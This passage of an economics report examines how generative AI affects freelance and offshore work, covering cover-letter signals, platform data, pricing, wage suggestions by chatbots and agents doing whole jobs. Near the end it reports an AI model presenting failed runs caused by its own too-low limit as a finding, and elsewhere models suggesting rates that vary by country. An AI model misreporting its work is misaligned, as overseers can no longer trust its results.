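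If accent software does work, it may mostly move jobs from one poorer country to another. TechSpot reports concern about the Philippines, which built its place in the industry on good English. An Indian agent whose accent no longer bothers American callers would be a closer substitute for a Filipino one. Critics also object that the software makes people "sound whiter", according to IBTimes UK's *Teleperformance uses AI to 'Neutralise' Indian Accents to Help Reduce Miscommunication*. Sanas denies this and says that many agents value the software because it reduces verbal abuse and brings more jobs to India and the Philippines.

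### When everyone can write a good application

A job application can help a client judge a programmer's skill. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal is informative if capable people can send it more easily than less capable people can. A good programmer can read a job post, see what the client needs and write a specific reply in a minute or two. A weak one would need much longer, so he reuses an old letter. A chatbot can write a specific reply for either of them in seconds, which makes such replies a weaker signal of skill.

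Galdin and Silbert tested whether this has happened. They used Freelancer.com's records of about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored each cover letter on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood the goal. Four were about general quality, such as correct English and a professional tone. Letters almost identical to another from the same applicant got zero for tailoring.

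Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where the average winning bid was $113. Most of this effect came from tailoring the letter to the job. A similar improvement in the letter's general quality helped only as much as cutting the bid by about $4 to $7. Hired applicants with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On average, applicants spent a minute and a half reading the post and writing the letter.

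Letters then became much better, but also much less useful. By the spring and summer of 2024, a letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant only as much as bidding $15 less, and it no longer predicted a five-star result. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that applicants spent more time on scored lower. Clients gave more weight to reputation. The value of a reputation one standard deviation better rose from $28 off the bid to $46, while the weight clients gave to price barely changed.

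These results also help explain why better English may have helped non-native speakers so little in getting hired. If clients for coding jobs paid little attention to polished writing, improving it could not win many new contracts. Better English might still help after hiring, when worker and client have to agree on what to build.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the AI tool that Freelancer.com introduced without warning in April 2023. The tool wrote a cover letter tailored to the job post in one click, and only members on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use it. The researchers could see who had used it, but clients could not. Their data cover 5.5 million letters for 107,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. They compared members who had the tool with members who didn't, before and after its launch,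 and accounted for the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 a month earlier.

Access to the tool raised the chance that a client would contact the applicant by 0.43 percentage points, from about 7%. For applicants who used it, the estimated gain was 3.56 points, an increase of about half. The statistical evidence for both figures is weak, and the gain faded after two months. The estimates for winning the job were too imprecise to show whether the tool had an effect. Applicants were also competing for the same jobs, so some of the extra contacts for people with the tool would probably otherwise have gone to people without it.

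Across the whole market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the client weakened by 51%, and the link with a job offer by 79%. Only about 17% of letters after the launch came from the tool, so a minority of AI-written letters was enough to make clients trust all letters less. The link between review scores and clients' replies strengthened by about 5%, but the link between review scores and final hiring decisions did not. Galdin and Silbert found a larger shift towards reputation in data from a year later, when clients had had more time to adjust. The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project did not change.

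Spending time editing the tool's letter still seems to help. More than three-quarters of applicants who used the tool sent its letter within a minute. Those who spent three and a half minutes longer than usual on it were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to win the job, when the average chance was 0.6%. Cui, Dias and Ye warn that the extra time may not have caused the difference, since people may edit more carefully when a job suits them.

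Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues found similar results in two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, most of all for weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters written by people.

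Software that only corrects mistakes may do less harm. Cui, Dias and Ye describe an earlier experiment on a similar platform, in which a tool that mostly fixed spelling and grammar helped applicants find work and employers were no less satisfied. Spelling is weak evidence of whether someone can program, so correcting it removes a misleading sign. A chatbot that writes the whole letter also removes useful evidence about the applicant.

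AI has also made the market more crowded by making applications easier to write. Applications per coding job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it, and each one was less than half as likely to win. Clients can use AI to write job posts too. In Wiles and Horton's experiment, reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, employers offered an AI draft were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing it, but the number of matches did not rise. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-assisted posts were vaguer, so applicants wasted time on them.

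### Who gains when clients rely on reviews

Established freelancers gain, wherever they live, because they already have reviews. To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT, then removed the information in cover letters and kept everything else the same. In the model, clients hired the most capable fifth of workers 19% less often and the least capable fifth 14% more often, and the average winning bid fell by 5%. More capable workers tended to need higher pay, so they could not easily win on price once their letters no longer showed their ability. Country, ratings and the speed of the application explained only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers.

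| Group of applicants | Change in hiring rate when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Newcomers with no completed jobs | −6.7% |
| Low reputation | −7.5% |
| Middle reputation | −2.6% |
| High reputation | +2.2% |
| South Asia | −2.5% |
| English-speaking countries | +4.5% |
| Rest of Europe | +0.3% |
| Other countries | −3.1% |

Losing cover letters as a signal therefore hurts newcomers and South Asians, the people better English was supposed to help. The effects by country are modest, but so are the gains Cao and Li find for non-native speakers. The simulation is also more extreme than reality, because in it clients learn nothing from letters, whereas in the actual data the value of a good letter fell by about two-fifths.

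The simulation also leaves out how AI helps workers on the job. In the customer support study, the weakest agents gained most from an AI assistant. If the same is true of freelancers, a client who can no longer identify the best applicant may lose less by hiring a weaker one.

### Preferences between countries

South Asians lose in the simulation partly because clients were already less willing to hire them. Galdin and Silbert estimated how much clients valued an applicant's country, apart from the price and the ability revealed by the letter. On average, a South Asian applicant had to bid about $49 less than one from an English-speaking country to be equally attractive for a job worth about $113. Clients liked applicants from the rest of Europe best, so English alone can't explain their preferences. These estimates don't show whether clients were prejudiced or had learned something about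 the work that the data miss.

The gap between applicants from South Asia and those from English-speaking countries was much smaller for people with strong reputations. Among newcomers who applied at similar speed, it was between $51 and $98. Among people with the best reputations, it ranged from $36 against the South Asian applicant to $16 in their favour. Some of these groups are small, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the pattern is plausible because clients who can see many satisfied customers have less reason to guess at an applicant's quality from their nationality.

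In *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, Zheng (2025) tried to isolate the effect of a freelancer's country on hiring. He used a language model to write pairs of fictional freelancer profiles with similar descriptions and the same ratings, completion rates and hourly rates. Each profile had a name typical of India or the United States to indicate the person's country. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then chose whom they would hire from each pair. In the 987 pairs with an Indian and an American of the same sex, they chose the American 58% of the time. The figure was 61% for pairs of men and 55% for pairs of women.

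The participants were not real clients and had no money at stake. Showing equal hourly rates may also have biased the result, because American freelancers usually charge far more than Indian ones, so an American at the same rate could look like a bargain. The experiment still suggests that a worker in India is treated less favorably than an American with the same record.

Software can pass such preferences on without anyone intending it. Freelancer.com's algorithm ranks applications mostly by reputation and past performance, and ignores letters and bids. Zheng also found that American freelancers get higher ratings than Indian ones on the live site. If clients rate Americans more generously for the same work, the algorithm will rank them higher for the next client. The higher ratings could also reflect better work, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

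There is less evidence on AI that reads and shortlists applications. A system trained on past hiring decisions would probably learn clients' preferences for some countries over others, and AI tools that suggest hourly rates raise a similar worry. A system that never saw applicants' names or countries might treat them more fairly than clients do, but if cover letters no longer help, it would have to judge them mostly by past reviews.

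### Why newcomers don't bid low

A newcomer without reviews could build a record by offering a low price for the first few jobs, but few do. In *Lower Prices, Lower Chances*, Wu describes two experiments run on a large freelance platform with Hamna Ahmed and Zunia Saif Tirmazee of the Lahore School of Economics to find out why. In a survey of 481 new freelancers from 37 low- and middle-income countries, 44% believed that a bid below the client's budget makes the worker look bad.

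To see if they were right, the researchers applied to 703 data-entry jobs from profiles of new and experienced freelancers in such countries, setting the bids at random. For newcomers, a low bid doubled the chance that the client read the application, from a base of 4.5%, and raised the chance of a reply by 54%, from a base of 3.4%. Low bids helped newcomers much more than experienced workers, which suggests that clients saw a newcomer's low bid as an attempt to build a reputation. The researchers turned down every reply to keep the profiles comparable, so they don't know how many would have led to a job. Wu estimates that consistent low bidders would earn twice as much in their first year, assuming that every reply leads to a job.

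New freelancers were also unsure of their ability. All 481 did a test task, and few could say how well they had done compared with the others. In the second experiment, the researchers told some of them their relative performance, told others that the employer would not judge quality by price, and told a third group both. They then invited everyone to apply for a better-paid job. Only 5.5% of those who got neither message bid below the budget. The messages raised that share by 9 to 15 percentage points. Among those told how they had performed, the good performers were the ones who cut their bids.

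Workers could find this out for themselves, but slowly. Wu estimates that a typical newcomer with mildly mistaken beliefs would need about 200 applications and $290 in fees, a quarter of a year's income in low-income countries. The estimate depends on how often clients respond, so it would be higher in a market where each application is less likely to succeed.

A low first bid makes sense only if it leads to better-paid work. Wu's jobs were in data entry, and if AI takes over such simple work, a newcomer may not find a first job at any price. The higher rates she expects to earn later also depend on what clients will pay for skilled work.

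### The cost of distance in the example

In the base example, halving the cost of distance from $15 to $7.50 an hour would cut the cost of a unit produced abroad from $50 to $37.50. A unit produced at home would still cost $60, so the client's saving would rise from 17% to 38%. Raising the output of the worker abroad by a third, with no gain at home, would have the same effect.

AI probably can't halve the whole cost through better language alone, because misunderstandings are only one part of it. If misunderstandings, checking and the risk of a bad hire each made up $5 of the $15, eliminating misunderstandings would cut the cost by a third. Again, these figures are invented.

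| Case | Misunderstandings | Checking and management | Risk of a bad hire | Cost per unit abroad | Client's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5 | $5 | $5 | $50 | 17% |
| Every part halves | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $37.50 | 38% |
| Only misunderstandings halve | $2.50 | $5 | $5 | $46 | 24% |
| Misunderstandings halve, risk of a bad hire doubles | $2.50 | $5 | $10 | $54 | 10% |

The third row roughly describes an established freelancer in Lahore. Her English improves, and clients can still see from her reviews that she is good. The last row is closer to a newcomer in the same city. AI improves her English just as much, which makes her easier to work with, but it also makes her riskier to hire because a careful application no longer sets her apart. Clients are also less sure about newcomers in their own country, but there they can more easily check a degree from a university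 they know or call a former employer.

Outsourcing firms and captive centres avoid much of this problem. They test and interview their own recruits, and clients judge the firm by its record instead of reading sixty letters. A capable graduate without reviews may find it easier to reach foreign clients through an employer than alone, if employers are still hiring beginners.

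## What clients pay when AI can do part of the job

Newcomers may not earn the higher rates they hope for later if clients can do part of the work themselves with a chatbot, or think they can. Freelance platforms are a good place to study this because clients buy work one job at a time and can quickly change what they buy. Researchers have studied the number of jobs on these platforms closely, but they know less about prices and very little about how the effects differ between countries.

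### The first losses

The earliest estimates cover the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job posts for writing and coding that AI could partly automate with posts for more manual work. Within eight months, posts for the automatable work had fallen by 21% relative to the others. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. Hasan (2026) cites both figures in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, a study of freelancers in Bangladesh.

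Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked freelancers instead of job posts. They followed about 80,000 people on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023 and compared those who sold writing, editing and proofreading with those in trades that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the other group. Designers and artists had nearly the same losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022.

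The average freelancer in the data earned around $200 a month on the site, so a 5% loss is only about $10. But the data end five months after ChatGPT's release, and they cover only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023, which leaves out anyone who had already quit. The losses were still growing when the data ended, according to *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary the three economists wrote for the Brookings think tank.

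Within the same trade, freelancers with the best records, including good reviews, seem to have lost more contracts and earnings than the rest, though Hui and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. They suggest this may be because clients have less reason to pay extra for a very good writer if ChatGPT lets an inexperienced one produce work that is nearly as good.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues found that demand fell for writing and translation, and most of all for short jobs. In work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled workers and fell for novices, according to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Experience therefore became more valuable for building things with AI, but less so in trades where AI could do the work. Qiao and colleagues compared translators with web developers up to October 2023. *AI and jobs.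 A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the web developers, unlike the translators, completed more tasks and earned more on average after ChatGPT's release.

Growth in AI work was far too small to offset the decline in other work. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, counted about 960,000 job posts on Freelancer.com between ChatGPT's release and April 2024, of which only 1.7% involved generative AI. Other posts declined steadily. By the end of the period, the trend amounted to roughly 600 fewer of them a day, on a site that averaged around 1,900 posts a day, compared with about 15 more generative AI posts a day. Some of the decline may have been unrelated to AI. The AI jobs had higher budgets, with a median minimum 42% above that of other jobs, but they also attracted almost twice as many bids.

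### What clients buy in 2026

Upwork and OpenAI have since published figures that run to mid-2026. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients post on Upwork. All six researchers work for Upwork or OpenAI, and both companies would like freelancing and AI to look compatible.

Content writing made up 14% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, but only 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. In the two years after early 2023, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, which evidently also fell. The table shows some of the largest recent changes in what clients ask for.

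| Type of work | Change in share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mobile app development | +2.27 points |
| Video and animation | +1.38 points |
| Software testing | +0.58 points |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.49 points |
| Data entry and transcription | −0.30 points |
| Content writing | −0.57 points |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 points |
| Web development | −1.98 points |

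Web development, which had gained share in 2023, lost the most. Some of the loss may come from developers switching from websites to apps, since mobile development gained about as much. Data entry also lost share, although Hui and colleagues had treated it as work that early AI tools would barely affect. A researcher who used data entry as an unaffected comparison group today would underestimate AI's harm to other kinds of work.

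These are shares, so a trade can gain share while its number of posts falls. Chin and colleagues also checked whether the types of work people used ChatGPT for most had lost share. From early 2023 to late 2025, 43 of 63 types fitted this pattern. Another 14 lost share even though few people used ChatGPT for them, and six gained share even though many did. So chatbots explain part of the change, but clients also have other reasons to buy more videos and fewer websites.

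Chin and colleagues compared job posts that involve AI, such as requests to build a chatbot or improve AI-generated text, with other posts of the same type in the same month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for the AI jobs. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly AI contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Longer work can account for most of the difference in budgets. A developer in Lahore who moves into AI work can therefore expect bigger projects at nearly the same hourly rate.

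### Whether clients still pay for skill

If AI makes workers' output more alike, clients may come to see the workers as interchangeable and choose more on price and less on skill. Economists call this commoditisation, and it matters for offshoring. In the model of Brinatti and colleagues, pay gaps between countries persist partly because clients don't treat workers from different places as interchangeable.

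In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for commoditisation on Upwork. In March 2026 they collected every profile that a search of the site could find, about 202,000. They kept the 49,610 people who had won at least one contract in 2022 and had listed a trade. These people won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, although about half of them won none in a typical quarter.

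An Upwork profile shows clients how the worker describes herself (including her title, skills and country), her credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), her reputation on the site and her hourly rate. Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to turn the text into numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. They then built a statistical model for each quarter to predict how many contracts each worker would win.

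To measure how much each kind of information contributed, they ran the prediction with all 16 combinations of the four and averaged how much the result changed when they added each one. Finally, they used difference-in-differences to see whether these contributions changed more in trades with high AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. Translation was the most exposed trade, and audio production had no exposure.

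| Change in the most exposed trades relative to unexposed ones | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three skill signals to predicted contracts | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of workers with strong profiles over those with weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of expensive workers over cheap ones | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

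The 7.8% drop in the second row reflects the overall fall in contracts, so it doesn't mean that clients care 7.8% less about skill. The four contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, so if exposed trades lose 7% of their contracts, the contributions must together fall by about as much. A profile that identifies someone as a translator predicts fewer contracts once there is less translation to do, even if the remaining clients choose as carefully as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall fall is mechanical, but stress that the contribution of price rose in spite of it.

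The last two rows are better evidence. Before ChatGPT, workers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones, and workers with high rates won more than those with low rates. Both leads have since shrunk more in trades exposed to AI than in other trades. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, workers with high rates should have gained.

To test whether these results could be due to chance, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among their 102 trades 2,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. Even for the past year, 12% of the shuffles produced as large a change as the real one in the lead of expensive workers, and 17% did in the lead of workers with strong profiles. Only 0.5% produced both changes at once. Either finding alone would therefore be weak evidence of commoditisation, and the case for it depends on the two together.

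The results also seem to conflict with Galdin and Silbert's finding that clients on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation by 2024. But Galdin and Silbert compared applicants for the same coding job, whereas Siddiq and Zhang compared workers across all trades, and software development has a low exposure score in their data. Clients may rely more on reviews when choosing between programmers, even as good reviews bring translators less work than they used to.

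The profiles come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so their descriptions and rates may differ from those that clients saw when they hired. This is probably a minor problem for rates, because workers' rates in 2026 were closely correlated (0.85) with their hourly pay before ChatGPT. Missing accounts are a bigger worry, because the data exclude freelancers who closed theirs before March 2026. If many of them left because work dried up, the true fall in contracts was larger than the measured one. Siddiq and Zhang also could not follow individual clients, so clients who used to pay for skill may simply have stopped hiring, perhaps because they now use AI themselves.

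The study counts contracts and does not measure whether pay fell. It shows that expensive workers lost some of their lead in winning contracts, which could happen even if no one changed their rate.

### Cheaper workers and poorer countries

Indian freelancers charge much less than American ones on average, so a shift towards cheaper workers should favour India. Siddiq and Zhang did not test this. Their measure of how workers present themselves includes country among many other details, but they did not report results by country.

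Even if cheaper workers mostly live in poorer countries, their gaining ground on expensive workers does not mean that those countries got more work. In the latest year of the data, contracts in the trades most exposed to AI were down 9.6%, and the lead of expensive workers had shrunk by 7.9%. If the two groups were equally common in those trades, the cheaper half would have lost about 6% of its contracts and the expensive half about 13%. This rough calculation suggests that clients cut back less on cheap workers, rather than hiring more of them.

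Clients may also be choosing cheaper workers close to home, for instance in poorer American states. On Freelancer.com, clients preferred applicants from English-speaking countries to those from South Asia, and clients who care less about skill might keep that preference.

A study by Yiu, Seamans and Raj comes closest to breaking results down by country. They analysed 6.6 million monthly records of job applications from 312,143 freelancers on a large global platform, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. Total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady after ChatGPT's release, which is compatible with the losses among writers because gains in other trades could have offset them. But established freelancers sent 51% to 62% fewer applications for nearly a year.

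Many people left copywriting and translation, where demand shrank, for other kinds of work. Demand held up better in software and data analysis but did not grow, while far more people began to bid for jobs. The increase was especially large among international freelancers, who may have used AI to make up for weak English or a lack of formal training. This supports Frey's argument that AI lets newcomers abroad enter professional work.

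Experienced freelancers in software and data responded by bidding for more low- and mid-value jobs and proportionally fewer worth over $1,000. The paper has since gone to the journal *Organization Science* as *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, with an Upwork researcher as a fourth author. It argues that ChatGPT reduced what freelancers could expect to earn in exposed trades. Chin and colleagues, who include that researcher, summarise it as showing that freelancers in more exposed trades aimed for higher-value contracts. The two accounts may describe different groups, since the move to lower-value jobs was in less exposed trades.

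The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell on one platform, which is evidence against the idea that poorer countries have gained an advantage from price-conscious clients. But this figure has no comparison group, and jobs for freelancers in rich countries may have fallen just as much. No published study has measured such an advantage, so it remains an inference.

### Who keeps a productivity gain

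A worker who finishes faster with AI creates a saving, but she may not keep it. In the invented example from the cost rule, a unit from the worker abroad costs the client $50. Suppose an AI assistant raises her output by 35%, from 0.6 to 0.81 units an hour. The weakest agents in the customer support trial gained about that much.

| Who benefits | Worker's pay per hour | Worker's pay per unit | Client's total cost per unit |
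|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $15 | $25 | $50 |
| Worker keeps the whole gain | $25.50 | $31.50 | $50 |
| Price per unit stays the same | $20.25 | $25 | $43.50 |
| Client keeps the whole gain | $15 | $18.50 | $37 |

In the third row, the worker charges the same for each unit but takes less time, so the client spends less per unit on checking and managing her work. She earns 35% more an hour.

The last row shows what competition tends to produce. If every rival abroad also becomes 35% more productive, some will cut their prices to win work, and the others will have to follow. Prices keep falling until workers earn $15 an hour again, as they did before, and the client pays $37 a unit instead of $50.

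She is then better off only if she gets more hours of work. Each hour costs the client $30, counting the cost of distance, so her hours grow only if clients abroad spend more in total on workers like her. They could do so because cheaper work makes new projects worthwhile, or because they move jobs from workers in their own countries to workers like her. If clients spend the same as before, they get 35% more work done and she earns what she earned without AI. If they need only the same amount of work, her hours fall by about a quarter.

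A worker who refuses to use AI earns less than that, about $11 an hour if she has to match the new price of $18.50 a unit while still finishing 0.6 units an hour. So rational freelancers will adopt the tools even when none of them end up better paid.

Real markets probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. Brinatti and colleagues found that a freelancer's pay follows most, but not all, of a change in rivals' pay. The type of contract also affects who gains when a freelancer works faster. About 61% of the contracts that Siddiq and Zhang studied had a fixed price, and on these the freelancer keeps the whole gain until clients start to offer smaller budgets. On an hourly contract, the client benefits at once unless the freelancer raises her rate.

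Workers with scarcer skills can keep more of what they save by using AI. Someone who can connect a company's billing system to an AI model, for example, has fewer rivals than someone who makes logos. But the premium in hourly rates for AI work on Upwork is 1.5%, which suggests that these skills are only slightly scarce, at least across the whole category.

The best test would track what clients pay for the same task over several years, which none of these studies does.

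### Bargaining in Bangladesh

Hasan's study shows how the gain can pass to clients in individual negotiations. Hasan, who had worked on platforms for three years, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in Bangla between May and August 2025. Eleven worked in design and media, nine in software and nine in marketing and writing. Twenty-five were students.

Twenty-one of them used generative AI in their work. Sixteen, including thirteen of those users, said that it was replacing freelance work. Eleven of the sixteen thought this would happen to others, naming beginners, people who don't update their skills, basic tasks or other trades. One web developer thought AI was very bad for graphic design and content writing, but said that web work was still in high demand. In the Upwork figures for the following year, web development lost more share than either graphic design or content writing.

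A woman whom Hasan calls Israt Jahan does search engine optimisation and social media marketing. She told him that when she quotes a price, clients sometimes offer less and, if asked why, say, "I can do this with AI, too." Even if they haven't tried it, the threat is enough to get them a lower price, as long as she believes they might leave. An exposure score would miss this because it measures what AI can do, not what clients believe it can do.

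Freelancers in one community had an unwritten rule that nobody should design a logo for less than five dollars. A participant who used to design logos said that people now charge one, two or three dollars. He blamed first the inexperienced newcomers who underbid, then AI and template sites such as Canva. He said the price fell as the work became easier. He had moved to academic writing, which has one of the highest exposure scores in Siddiq and Zhang's list of trades.

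Clients also did the easy part of the job themselves. One developer said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck and then look for someone to finish it, and that person has to be fairly senior. A graphic designer said that clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, and she has to redo it. The work that remains may pay better per hour, but there is less of it, and a beginner can't do it.

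Hasan calls this situation an adoption bind. Each freelancer adopts AI to avoid being replaced by it, but pay for the work falls because rivals and clients use the same tools. This closely matches the last row of the table, where everyone becomes faster and nobody earns more per hour. Hasan points out that the menial tasks AI takes over, which are a nuisance to American office workers, were part of what many of his participants sold.

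The evidence for falling prices is thin. Only three participants directly described price pressure, and four described clients expecting more. None said that using AI had lowered their own prices. Hasan found his participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so most were young and many were probably at the cheap end of the market, where prices would fall first. He heard what clients said only through the participants. A language model made a first pass at classifying the answers, and Hasan alone made the final decisions. He presents the adoption bind as an idea to test. The interviews show that this kind of bargaining happens, but not how often.

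### The rates that AI models suggest

Freelancers and clients who don't know what rate to set can ask a chatbot, and if many do, the answers could influence pay. In *When AI Sets Wages*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai asked eight AI models to suggest an hourly rate for each of 60,000 freelancers on a large platform, who worked in accounting, web development, virtual assistance, data analysis, graphic design and social media marketing. The freelancers charged $23.60 an hour on average, while the models' average suggestions ranged from $30.72 to $45.77.

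To see how much location mattered, the researchers changed only the country in the profiles of freelancers in the Philippines and the United States. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The other models behaved similarly.

| Whose profiles | What they actually charged | Suggested rate, labelled Philippines | Suggested rate, labelled United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers in the Philippines | $12.41 | $19.07 | $39.40 |
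| Freelancers in the United States | $58.76 | $32.81 | $71.12 |

Labeling a freelancer American roughly doubled the rate the model suggested for the same skills and experience. One reason is that the researchers told the model to consider location along with skills and experience. When they told it to ignore location, labeling the Philippine profiles American still raised their suggested rates by 54%. A much more forceful instruction reduced the increase to 25%. The model did not vary its suggestions by gender unless explicitly told to.

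Whether this is bias depends on what the freelancer wants from the answer. A designer in Manila who asks for $39 an hour because an American would get it may win no work, so a lower figure can be sound advice in the current market. The model's suggestion of $19 is also more than 50% above what such freelancers actually charge. But if everyone followed this advice, the pay gap would persist. Freelancers in both countries would ask for more, and the American would still ask for twice as much.

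Following the advice could also backfire if clients are becoming more sensitive to price. Cohen and colleagues warn that employers may hire less if suggested rates exceed what they are willing to pay. The researchers did not observe what happened to freelancers who used the suggestions, so the effect on actual pay is unknown.

McGill University announced these results in October 2025 (*When AI is used to set wages, it sets them higher*), so many of the models tested are now old. Newer models still put different dollar values on the time of people in different countries, at least when the question is about waiting. For *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), He, Goethals and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of 193 countries, they asked each model whether a user from there should accept a sum between $1 and $25 for a one-hour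 delay to an appointment.

On average, the models accepted $12.20 on behalf of Europeans and $7.50 on behalf of Africans. For two of the Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, average income explained more than 80% of the differences between countries. The others were less consistent, and one wording of the question led Mistral Large 3 to give every country the maximum of $25. These amounts are for an hour of waiting, not work, so they don't predict what wages the models would suggest. But they make it likely that newer models still take a person's country into account when they put a price on her time.

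Cohen and colleagues suggest that freelancers leave out their location when they ask AI what to charge. For the American profiles, the rate GPT-4o suggested without a location was close to what the freelancers charged, and well above the rates it suggested for most of the countries tested. A designer in Manila could get a higher figure this way, but her clients would still see the country on her profile.

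## When AI does whole jobs: which country keeps which work

AI agents can now finish some paid remote jobs on their own. The rate a chatbot suggests to a designer in Manila matters only while clients still need a designer. If an agent does the whole job, the client has no reason to compare wages in Manila and Ohio, but if it does only most of the job, someone still has to check and finish the work, and that person could live in either place.

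### What agents can finish alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI can do whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, graphic design, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files, and the work a paid professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and files, and human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the professional.

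According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. That is about $17 an hour, close to the $18 median asking price that Brinatti and colleagues found on a large platform.

| Results published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at the index's release | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
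| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the November score comes from a comparison Anthropic published with the model. The next best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%. Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, warns that 41.3% is a score on selected projects, not a share of the world's jobs.

The July score covers only 218 of the 240 projects because the American government restricted access to Fable 5 before evaluators had seen the rest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The rate on those 218 was 16.1%, and it would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the others. The best score has since more than doubled from either figure in about four months.

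A freelancer in Lahore can't protect herself from AI simply by taking longer jobs. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety compared AI agents' success rates with the time each project had taken a professional, and found that agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. They failed at some tasks that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

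Other tests use work that depends more on knowing the employer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave agents tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria, but that Epoch would have sent back or thrown out the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under test. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, Hong repeated the test with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2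 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard.

The two tests resemble different ways that skilled work crosses borders. A project in the Remote Labor Index is like a job on Upwork, where a stranger gets a brief and returns a file. Epoch's tasks are closer to what an employee in a captive centre does, because they require knowledge of the organisation's habits and earlier decisions. Agents did worse on Epoch's tasks, which suggests that they threaten freelancers sooner than staff, though Epoch is a small research group whose work may not be typical.

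### Adding the machine to the cost example

In the invented example from the cost rule, a unit of work is what a worker at home finishes in an hour. It costs $60 at home and $50 abroad, so the client saves $10 by hiring abroad. If an AI agent does the unit for $3 and a person at home checks it in 10 minutes, the check costs $10 at $60 an hour and the total is $13.

A checker abroad costs $30 an hour, counting the cost of distance. If she is slower at checking by the same proportion as before, she takes 16.7 minutes, which costs $8.33. The total is then $11.33 a unit, so hiring abroad saves $1.67. The table shows what happens as the agent leaves people less to do.

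| Human time per unit, at home speed | Cost at home | Cost abroad | Saving from hiring abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, no AI | $60 | $50 | $10 |
| 30 minutes | $33 | $28 | $5 |
| 10 minutes | $13 | $11.33 | $1.67 |
| 2 minutes | $5 | $4.67 | $0.33 |

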